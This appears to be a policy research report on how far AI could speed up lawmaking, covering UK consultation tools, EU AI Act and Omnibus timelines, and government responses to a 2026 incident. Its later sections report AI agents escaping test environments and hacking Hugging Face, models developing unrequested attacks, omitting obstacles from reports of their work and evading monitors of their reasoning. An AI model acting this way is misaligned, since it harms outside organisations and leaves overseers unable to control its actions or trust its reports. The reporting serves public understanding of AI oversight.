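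Other parts of the job remain slow. The Scottish experts found approving the themes so demanding that Makinson and colleagues considered the process unsustainable for future consultations. When DSIT used the technology behind Consult on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials found the main themes sooner but still had to read every response to write the report, according to Incubator for AI's *Insights*. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the total time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which would make the work 2 to 3.3 times as fast. The estimate is based partly on rough costs and staff feedback.

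The *Insights* list, which runs to June 2026, includes no Consult evaluation from that year. English councils have, however, tested a similar tool, PlanAI, on consultations about local development plans. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that in the first trial, PlanAI took 16 minutes to do analysis that took about 18.5 hours by hand. Five more planning authorities then tried it, and some spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and repeating the analysis until the results were usable. If two weeks of that preparation were necessary with or without AI, the whole job would take about 10 working days instead of 12.5, which is a 1.2-fold speed-up rather than a 69-fold one.

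### Lex and Parlex

The Incubator's other policy tools help officials find information. Lex searches 63,000 court cases and UK legislation going back to 1267, including 1.5 million sections of law. Officials can connect it to an AI assistant and ask questions in plain English. In 2024 the team presented Lex as a tool for legal drafters, but its current description covers searching and summarising law, not writing it. Lex is in live use and open to the public. The Incubator has not published an evaluation of Lex, so nobody outside the team can tell how much time it saves.

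Parlex searches parliamentary debates, written questions and committee hearings. A team preparing a bill can use it to find out which members have spoken on the subject and what they objected to, then change the bill before introducing it. Incubator for AI's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* presents Parlex as a guide to how Parliament might react to a policy. But in its official record, DSIT says Parlex is not intended to predict what happens to a bill, and warns that it may miss tone and the wider political context.

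Three users told the Incubator that researching a member of Parliament took them one to three minutes with Parlex, and guessed that it would have taken 30 to 60 minutes without it. The Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office got the tool in November 2025, and it had more than 700 active users by July 2026. These users probably save time, but they cannot learn from the tool what a member would accept in exchange for a vote.

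### If analysis took days

Scotland's cosmetic procedures bill gives some idea of how much time faster analysis of consultation responses could save. The Scottish Government first consulted on the subject in 2020 and published its analysis in July 2022, according to its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Faster analysis might have saved many months. But the government then waited another 29 months before opening its next consultation, in December 2024, and during that time there were no new responses for AI to read.

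The second consultation, which Consult helped to analyse, closed on 14 February 2025. The evaluation was ready by 20 March, and the government announced a bill on 6 May. The government released its findings in late June, more than four months after the consultation closed. Officials had spent part of that time deciding what to propose, and they still had to complete impact assessments and consider whether the UK Internal Market Act, which protects trade between the four nations, would cause problems for the new rules.

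The water review followed a similar sequence. The government said in its announcement that Consult sped up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but did not estimate by how much. According to *Independent Commission for Water*, the British and Welsh governments still had to respond to the commission's report and consult again on their proposals, including possible legislation.

After ministers settle a bill's content, each House of Parliament debates its principles, examines the text in detail and votes. The two Houses normally have to agree on the same wording before the bill can become law. Many Acts then require ministers to make regulations before the main provisions take effect.

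The law sometimes requires a consultation at that stage. An Act of 2022 lets ministers create a licensing scheme for cosmetic procedures in England, but only after consulting the people they consider appropriate. The government opened that consultation in September 2023, as *The licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures in England* explains. Ministers have no general duty to consult before introducing a bill, but when they do consult, courts expect them to give people enough time to reply and to consider the replies conscientiously.

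These duties set a minimum, though not a fixed number of weeks. The Scottish and water consultations were each open for eight weeks, and faster analysis would not have shortened either. It is less clear whether officials have properly considered an answer that only an AI has read. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about this and says it is working through them with lawyers. If courts required a person to read every answer, the speed-up from AI would stay small. Parliament could choose to relax a statutory duty to consult or set aside its usual intervals between debates.

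### Speeding up agreement as well

One reason to expect more from AI is that policymaking has many steps like these. Officials could use AI to search existing law, find likely objections, compare amendments and look for a compromise that several parties might accept. AI could also make compliance easier to check, as Carlsmith suggested, which might remove one obstacle to agreement.

The table extends the earlier example of a 24-month law, using an invented division of the time. AI makes drafting and consultation analysis ten times faster in the third column. In the last column, it also halves the time people need to decide, negotiate and vote.

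| Stage | Without AI | Faster drafting and analysis | Faster agreement too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 3 months | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Consultation open to the public | 2 months | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis of the answers | 3 months | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Decisions, negotiation and votes | 16 months | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 24 months | 18.6 | 10.6 |

Faster drafting and analysis save more than five months, but the law still misses the 12-month deadline. If AI also halved the time to reach agreement, the law would meet the deadline and finish before the open-ended research project, which took 13.2 months. The asymmetry claim would then be wrong for that comparison. But the British evaluations measured only sorting and searching, not whether AI helps politicians agree, and a bill may spend much of the 16 months waiting for ministers to give it priority.

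### Slow adoption

Governments also have to use the tools. Consult had its first live test in early 2025, and by July 2026 the Incubator had tested it on 26 live consultations. The government holds around 500 consultations a year, so this was about 4% of those held in the period. In September 2026 the team had a waiting list and was not accepting new consultations, and it planned a wider rollout for 2027, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. On that schedule, a tool that cost £240 to run on 50,000 responses will have taken about two years to go from its first live test to general use, whereas AI companies can give a new model to their own researchers as soon as it works.

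Some of this delay is justified, because departments have to protect people's data, settle legal questions and find out whether the tool works on new subjects. The public also has a say. In group discussions with 144 people, the innovation charity Nesta found strong support for Consult, and participants welcomed its human checks. Greater Cambridge let people opt out of having AI summarise their comments. About 5% did, and officials analysed their comments by hand.

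Some tools spread quickly. The Incubator developed Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, in 2025 and had made it available to every local planning authority in England by June 2026. It estimates that Extract halves the time councils spend creating these records, including the time people spend correcting the output. Officials can also adopt commercial assistants without waiting for a government team to build something. The Incubator retired Redbox, its own chatbot, after more than 6,000 officials had used it, because departments were getting Microsoft Copilot and similar products. Lex already works with such assistants, so officials can use them to search the law faster.

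## How long the EU AI Act took, and where AI could have saved time

The British tools shortened single steps of policymaking. Each stage of the European Union's AI Act has a public date, so we can measure how long all the steps took together. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament must then approve the same text.

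### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, national governments settled their position on 6 December 2022. Parliament took longer. The two members leading its work presented a draft report in April 2022, which drew more than 3,000 amendments, according to the Commission's website Futurium. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including business registration requirement*.

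Negotiators for the institutions met in five of the next seven months and reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after a three-day final session. Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed on 21 May. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Act was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, just over 39 months after the proposal.

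The Act phased in its requirements. Bans on the most harmful practices applied six months after it entered into force, and duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, applied after a year. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, and the remaining rules a year later.

### A stage-by-stage estimate

The table shows estimates of how much time AI could have saved, assuming as before that it does its share of the work ten times faster. The shares are guesses, because the dates show when each stage ended but not how people spent their time.

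| Stage | Main activity | Actual months | Share AI speeds up | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to April 2022 | Analysing the proposal, drafting Parliament's report | 12.0 | 50% | 6.6 |
| April 2022 to June 2023 | Sorting amendments, negotiating within each institution | 13.8 | 20% | 11.3 |
| June to December 2023 | Negotiating between institutions | 5.8 | 10% | 5.3 |
| December 2023 to July 2024 | Legal checks, translation, final votes, signature | 7.1 | 50% | 3.9 |
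| July to August 2024 | Notice before entry into force | 0.7 | 0% | 0.7 |
| **Proposal to entry into force** | | **39.4** | **33%** | **27.8** |
| August 2024 to August 2026 | Preparation by companies and regulators | 24.0 | 0% | 24.0 |
| **Proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models** | | **63.4** | **20%** | **51.8** |

AI could have saved a large share of the time spent on translation because EU laws appear in 24 languages, although lawyers would still have to check that every version means the same thing. It could not have shortened the two years of preparation before enforcement, because the Act itself fixes the dates. Even if a company used AI to comply within a week, enforcement would not start earlier.

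AI would have sped up about a third of the work done before the Act entered into force, so the formula from the first section gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.67 + 0.033), or about 1.4. The Act would have entered into force in August 2023 instead of August 2024. Even instant analysis, drafting and translation would have saved only about another five weeks. The speed-up falls to 1.2 if every share in the table is halved and rises to 2.4 if every share is doubled, in which case the Act would still have taken 16 months.

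The count leaves out the Commission's writing before April 2021. In October 2020, EU leaders had asked it for a clear definition of high-risk AI. If the Commission spent all the months from then until April 2021 on work that AI could have done ten times faster, the speed-up measured from October 2020 would be 1.6 times.

These figures are more favorable to lawmaking than those for the invented 24-month law, which AI sped up by a factor of only 1.1, and they come close to the 1.8 estimated for open-ended research. They also suggest that AI's help could matter under short timelines. A law that took as long as the Act would become enforceable a little more than five years after its proposal, too late for someone who expects AI to automate most research within five years. With the savings in the table, it would become enforceable after about four years and four months.

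### ChatGPT arrives halfway through

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. That works for software with one purpose, but a chatbot can screen job applicants, write poems and explain chemistry. The Council's position of December 2022 therefore added provisions for general-purpose systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so governments must have seen this problem before ChatGPT made it widely known.

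Parliament had more time to react. Its June 2023 position added rules for the models underlying such products, including those behind ChatGPT. The final Act contains rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers of the most advanced models have to address risks such as chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These rules are the most important parts of the Act for AI safety, and legislators added them after the proposal.

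On the faster schedule in the table, Parliament would have adopted its position in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The negotiators would then have had to reopen the text or pass a law with weaker rules for general-purpose AI models. In this case the slow procedure produced a better law, though passing the Act early and amending it soon afterwards might have worked as well.

AI can redraft a chapter in minutes, but it cannot settle whether governments want to regulate models as well as uses. New developments in AI can raise more questions like this while a bill is being negotiated. If AI progress has doubled in pace, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, 27.8 months of lawmaking now spans as much progress as 55.6 months did before, so a law made 1.4 times as fast as the Act would still be more exposed to surprises than the Act was.

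### The eight-month Omnibus

By 2025, companies still lacked the overdue technical standards that would show them how to comply with the high-risk rules, and national governments were behind in setting up the bodies that would check them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, cites both delays as reasons for amending the Act.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. The Council and Parliament instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Both institutions had their positions by 26 March 2026, according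 to a timeline published by Mondaq, and they reached a deal on 7 May. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

| Stage | AI Act | Omnibus | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to both institutions' positions | 784 days | 127 days | 6.2 |
| Positions to deal | 178 days | 42 days | 4.2 |
| Deal to publication | 216 days | 78 days | 2.8 |
| Publication to entry into force | 20 days | 3 days | 6.7 |
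| Total | 1,198 days (39.4 months) | 250 days (8.2 months) | 4.8 |

The Omnibus moved 4.8 times as fast as the Act. That is a much larger speedup than the factor of 1.4 that AI might have achieved, and nothing in the official accounts suggests that AI was responsible for it.

The deadline of 2 August 2026 probably mattered most. If the Omnibus had not passed before then, the high-risk duties would have started without the standards that companies needed. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) describes adoption by that date as a priority. The official text came out nine days before the deadline, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute.

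The task was also smaller, because legislators were amending a law whose structure they had already agreed on. The Council and Parliament worked in parallel, too. The Council's presidency circulated three drafts between January and early March while Parliament's committees prepared their own, and both had their positions ready within two weeks of each other. For the original Act, Parliament finished six months after the Council.

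It is also easier to agree on postponing duties than on creating them, but the Omnibus did quickly create one new restriction, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Council and Parliament added the ban themselves after a scandal over the chatbot Grok. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December, less than a year later. But hardly anyone defends such images, while limits on training advanced AI would have powerful opponents, so the speed of this ban is a poor guide to how fast those limits could pass.

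The stage between deal and publication, which includes legal checks and translation, shrank least. If AI did half of that work ten times faster, the stage would shorten from 78 days to 43, and the whole Omnibus would take about seven months.

AI might have saved more time outside the legislature. The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, which is longer than the 11.6 months that AI saves in the first table. The duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. According to Pinsent Masons, the delay gives policymakers time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. Standards take a lot of technical writing, so AI could have shortened some of the delay. But experts from companies and governments also have to agree on the standards, and the published dates do not show whether writing them or agreeing on them held them up.

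### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for the first year, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

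The Commission was barely ready. It adopted the detailed procedure for these cases on 20 July, according to the law firm Sorainen. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the new enforcement team has 38 officials. The policy organisation Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some developers had to explain how they secure their models, monitor them after release and arrange outside evaluations. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and about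 their failure to publish summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has since asked for more detail, including how the companies changed their safety practices. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

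Four months after its powers began, the Commission had fined neither company. AI could help 38 officials read thousands of pages of replies, and it would probably save more time here than in negotiating the Act. Companies would still get time to answer each request and to defend themselves before a fine. The Commission may also face a dispute about whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act has exemptions for research. However, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

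### Why lawmakers take their time

Some of the 39 months served a purpose that a faster procedure would have to serve in another way. The simplest example is notice, because people need to know what a law requires before they can obey it, and companies may need time to redesign a product. Three days between publication and entry into force were enough for the Omnibus largely because it postponed duties, but would have been unreasonable for the original Act.

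People also need time to object before a law binds them. Seven chambers of national parliaments sent the European Parliament their views on the Act between June 2021 and April 2023, according to the European Parliament's *COM(2021)0206*. The French Senate's contribution arrived on 3 April 2023, more than two months before Parliament adopted its position. On the faster schedule in the first table, it would have arrived about a week after the final deal. AI could have helped the senators study the proposal sooner, but they would still have needed time to debate it.

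Consultation can also expose mistakes while they are easy to fix. The European Commission skipped public consultations and impact assessments for urgent proposals on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling, which the European Ombudsman examined in its *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026). The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, did not examine the AI Omnibus in that decision. Commission departments normally get ten days to comment on a proposal, or 48 hours if it is urgent, according to ESG Today's *EU Watchdog Says Commission Failed to Follow Procedures*. For the sustainability package they got less than 24 hours, over a weekend. The Ombudsman found that the failings together amounted to maladministration.

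The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to hurry and must be able to decide quickly. In April 2026 it listed what can make a proposal urgent, including an expected crisis, the consequences of waiting and the political context. The organisations that had complained object that political context could justify almost anything. They want to limit urgency to well-defined situations such as natural disasters and health emergencies. A credible warning of imminent danger from AI would easily meet the Commission's test and could reasonably meet a stricter one.

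A slow process can still produce a flawed law. The Act took 39 months, but its timetable for high-risk systems lasted less than two years. Legislators also had to use the Omnibus to clarify what counts as a safety component, because the original definition could have classified too many systems as high-risk. Legislators who expect short timelines could reasonably accept more such mistakes to pass laws faster, provided they can correct them as quickly as they passed the Omnibus.

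AI could reduce the downside of that exchange. When the Commission skips an impact assessment, it promises to publish a shorter analysis within three months of its proposal. For the AI Omnibus, an analysis that took the full three months would have appeared after the Council's first two drafts and Parliament's draft report. With AI, officials could probably finish this analysis by the day of the proposal. The law would pass no sooner, but legislators would have the evidence while still deciding what to change.

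## What governments and companies did after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

A fixed deadline probably helped the EU pass the AI Omnibus almost five times as fast as the original Act. The response to the attack gives some idea of whether a shock can also speed up governance.

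| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Response | Binding or voluntary | New or already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | before it | Illinois enacts SB 315, whose audits start in 2028 | Binding | Under way |
| 23 July | 7 | Members of the US House unveil an AI "kill switch" bill | Not yet law | New |
| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training | Voluntary | New |
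| 31 August | 46 | Anthropic says it halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Voluntary | New |
| September | 47–76 | California's governor signs AI bills | Binding | Under way |
| 20 September | 66 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | Voluntary | New |
| 26 September | 72 | The US and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Voluntary | Channel new, talks agreed in May |
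| 28 September | 74 | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | New |
| 29 September | 75 | President Trump and six technology companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary | New |
| October | 77–107 | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Backed by binding law | Under way, through the AI Act |
| 19 November | 126 | The US and Chinese presidents agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Voluntary | Part of the same talks |

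Every binding measure in the table came from work that began before the attack. California's legislators had to introduce their bills by February, but they can amend bills later, so the attack may have influenced the wording. The measures that began after the attack were all voluntary, except for a bill that has not passed.

The companies acted within weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had by then disclosed break-ins by its own models, so its pause was probably not only a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

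### Congress had a bill before the attack

Jay Obernolte, a Republican in the House of Representatives, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, a month before the attack. It would require AI developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models' safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend work on a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe.

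More proposals soon followed. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley called for a law making companies liable for attacks by their agents at a hearing on 30 September (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). By mid-November, he and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy had a bill. On 4 December, 141 days after the disclosure, legislators still had no clear consensus on the core of a final law, according to the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

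If House members wrote the kill switch bill from scratch after the disclosure, drafting took at most 7 of those 141 days, or about 5%, so an AI that wrote it instantly would have saved at most a week. A careful bill takes longer to write than a short one, but the FRONTIER Act already existed.

The obstacles were political. Legislators disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws on AI. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November so that it would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not accepted the changes. Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back.

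The attack may have changed who makes the laws more than the laws themselves. In one exit poll after the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though many may have been thinking of data centres' electricity use rather than rogue agents. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but the new members don't take office until January, almost six months after the attack.

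Even then, the Democrats will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome delaying tactics, so a united Democratic party would be four short. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

### Six days for the Coronavirus Act

Parliaments can move far faster when they want to. British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. The bill ran to more than 300 pages, but officials could build on one they had drafted years earlier for an influenza pandemic. The government had a large majority, the opposition agreed that the country needed emergency powers, and the virus was already spreading. Parliament limited most of the powers to two years and had to vote every six months on whether to keep them.

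Britain had a draft and the political will to pass it, and did so in six days. Congress lacked the will to pass its own draft, the FRONTIER Act, and still had not done so after five months. Because both already had drafts, AI drafting would have made little difference.

A break-in at a technology company is a much smaller shock than a pandemic, so Congress might act faster after something worse. It is also hard to predict what will move legislators to act. A bipartisan group of senators began negotiating an AI safety bill in September, and people familiar with the talks said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

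Covid-19 gave governments time to change course after the first deaths. The first AI incident serious enough to unite Congress might not.

### Quick rules under old laws

Governments can also issue binding rules quickly under existing laws. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, of being a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted AI chips.

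On 16 November, 18 days after the report, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting such chips in overseas data centres. The rule did not need a vote in Congress. A week later the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues do not show that the scandal prompted the rule, and officials may have been working on it for months.

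No US official had a comparable power over the training of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would create one, so a law that takes years to pass could later let an official act within days. The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic in October because legislators had finished the AI Act two years earlier. Judging governance only by how fast it responds to a crisis overlooks the value of this earlier work.

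Congress can save time by attaching new rules to a bill it expects to pass anyway. In November, members of both parties wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and both parties' House leaders supported the idea. Attaching rules this way shortens the wait for a vote, which AI cannot do, but it leaves less opportunity to debate them.

### What the voluntary measures are worth

One could object that the fast responses only look like governance, because quick measures tend to be weak, voluntary or late to take effect. The White House accord fits this description best. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. They promised to:

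- monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an independent outsider assess the safeguards
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of the process

These are sensible promises, and the call for outside assessment overlaps with the FRONTIER Act. But nobody can enforce them in court, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations required before a model's release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

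The accord might still lead to a law. According to its text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that have already hired auditors would have less to lose from a law requiring auditors. But the accord could also make a law less likely if it lets politicians who prefer self-policing argue that the companies have solved the problem.

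OpenAI's September pause is a stronger counterexample to the objection. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, the company stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October.

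AI found dangerous weaknesses in days, which is close to what supporters of automated safety research hope for. But the agents were testing computer security, where an escape is easy to recognise, and it is harder to test whether a model is aligned. The agents also had time for this work only because managers had decided to stop training, though that pause took effect far faster than any law could have.

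But nobody outside OpenAI could hold it to the pause. The company alone decided when its defences were good enough, and it resumed training on 1 October without announcing this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A law could give reviewers the right to check such fixes.

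An 11-day pause is also too short for lawmaking. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, wants to halt all frontier AI development, partly to give Congress time to write good legislation. On the schedule in the first worked example, such a halt would have to last 24 months. Companies are unlikely to stop for that long unless a binding agreement also covers their rivals.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

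The talks between the United States and China started before the attack. The two presidents had agreed to them by May, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In September the two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The attack shows why the United States and China might need a channel for discussing AI incidents. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure during a test, Beijing could mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports doubts about whether the channel would prevent this, because its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an AI arms control treaty very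 unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans as one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is valuable if both sides keep to it, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the military.

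The two governments had plans for an incident channel about four months after they agreed in general terms to talk. That is quick for diplomacy between rivals, but they had not agreed to limit how companies build AI.

### Binding but late

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires audits instead of relying on voluntary promises, but the audits don't start until 2028, at least 17 months later. OpenAI hopes to have an AI system capable of more advanced research by March 2028, so the auditors may be starting work just as the models they examine begin to do much of the research.

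Some of the delay is reasonable because auditors need standards, staff and access to the companies' systems. AI could help with the standards more than with staff or access. But for someone who expects AI to automate most research by 2027, an audit in 2028 is too late, even if the law is well written.

### A failed test and a company decision

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which no law required, depended on both research and the authority to act on it. The model improved on its predecessors in some respects, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks or tell users accurately what it had done. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September.

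In the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute published test results for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model OpenAI had released at the start of September. In a simulation with some of its cyber safeguards switched off, the model developed and tested attacks nobody had asked for in 38.8% of runs. That was more than four times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). The institute has no legal power to make a company withdraw a model.

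OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning.

Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently; for example, GPT-6.2 could have been much better at staying within its tasks. But OpenAI both chose the standard and judged whether its own product met it, and it earns money when it decides that the product does.

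The security work during the September pause revealed a smaller example of a result that nobody had used. OpenAI's team found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February but had not released a new version, because nobody knew the error was a security risk. Users got the corrected version only after OpenAI reported the danger.

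### Better tests and stronger rules

An invented example shows how technical work and governance depend on each other. Suppose tests detect 60% of dangerous models and companies withhold half of the models that fail. Then 30% of dangerous models (60% × 50%) stay off the market. The table shows how that share changes if researchers improve the tests, if a law makes companies withhold 90% of the models that fail, or both.

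| Share of dangerous models that tests detect | Companies withhold 50% of failed models | Companies withhold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 90% | 45% | 81% |

Better tests stop an extra 15% of dangerous models without the law and an extra 27% with it. Even if AI made the tests perfect, half of the dangerous models would reach the market if companies still withheld only half of the models that failed. A strict law is also limited, because it can stop only the models that the tests detect.

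This is a reason not to treat the two kinds of work as rivals, but they still compete for people and money. Which one should get the next researcher depends on the real numbers, which nobody knows. If companies already withheld 95% of models that failed, a law would add little and better tests would clearly be the priority. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so at least one company will sometimes shelve a model. But that was a single decision made under unusual public scrutiny, and it is weak evidence of how often companies would do the same when a rival is ahead.

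A law could also make the tests worse, because a company that would lose a product by failing a test has a reason to choose easier tests or look less hard for problems. The proposals for outside assessment matter because someone independent would have to choose or repeat the tests.

Those assessors would need methods that researchers are still developing. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would require audits of companies' recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI with little human involvement. Auditors would have to measure how much AI is speeding up a company's research, but METR's estimate of this for Anthropic was too imprecise to enforce a legal limit of, say, twice the earlier pace.
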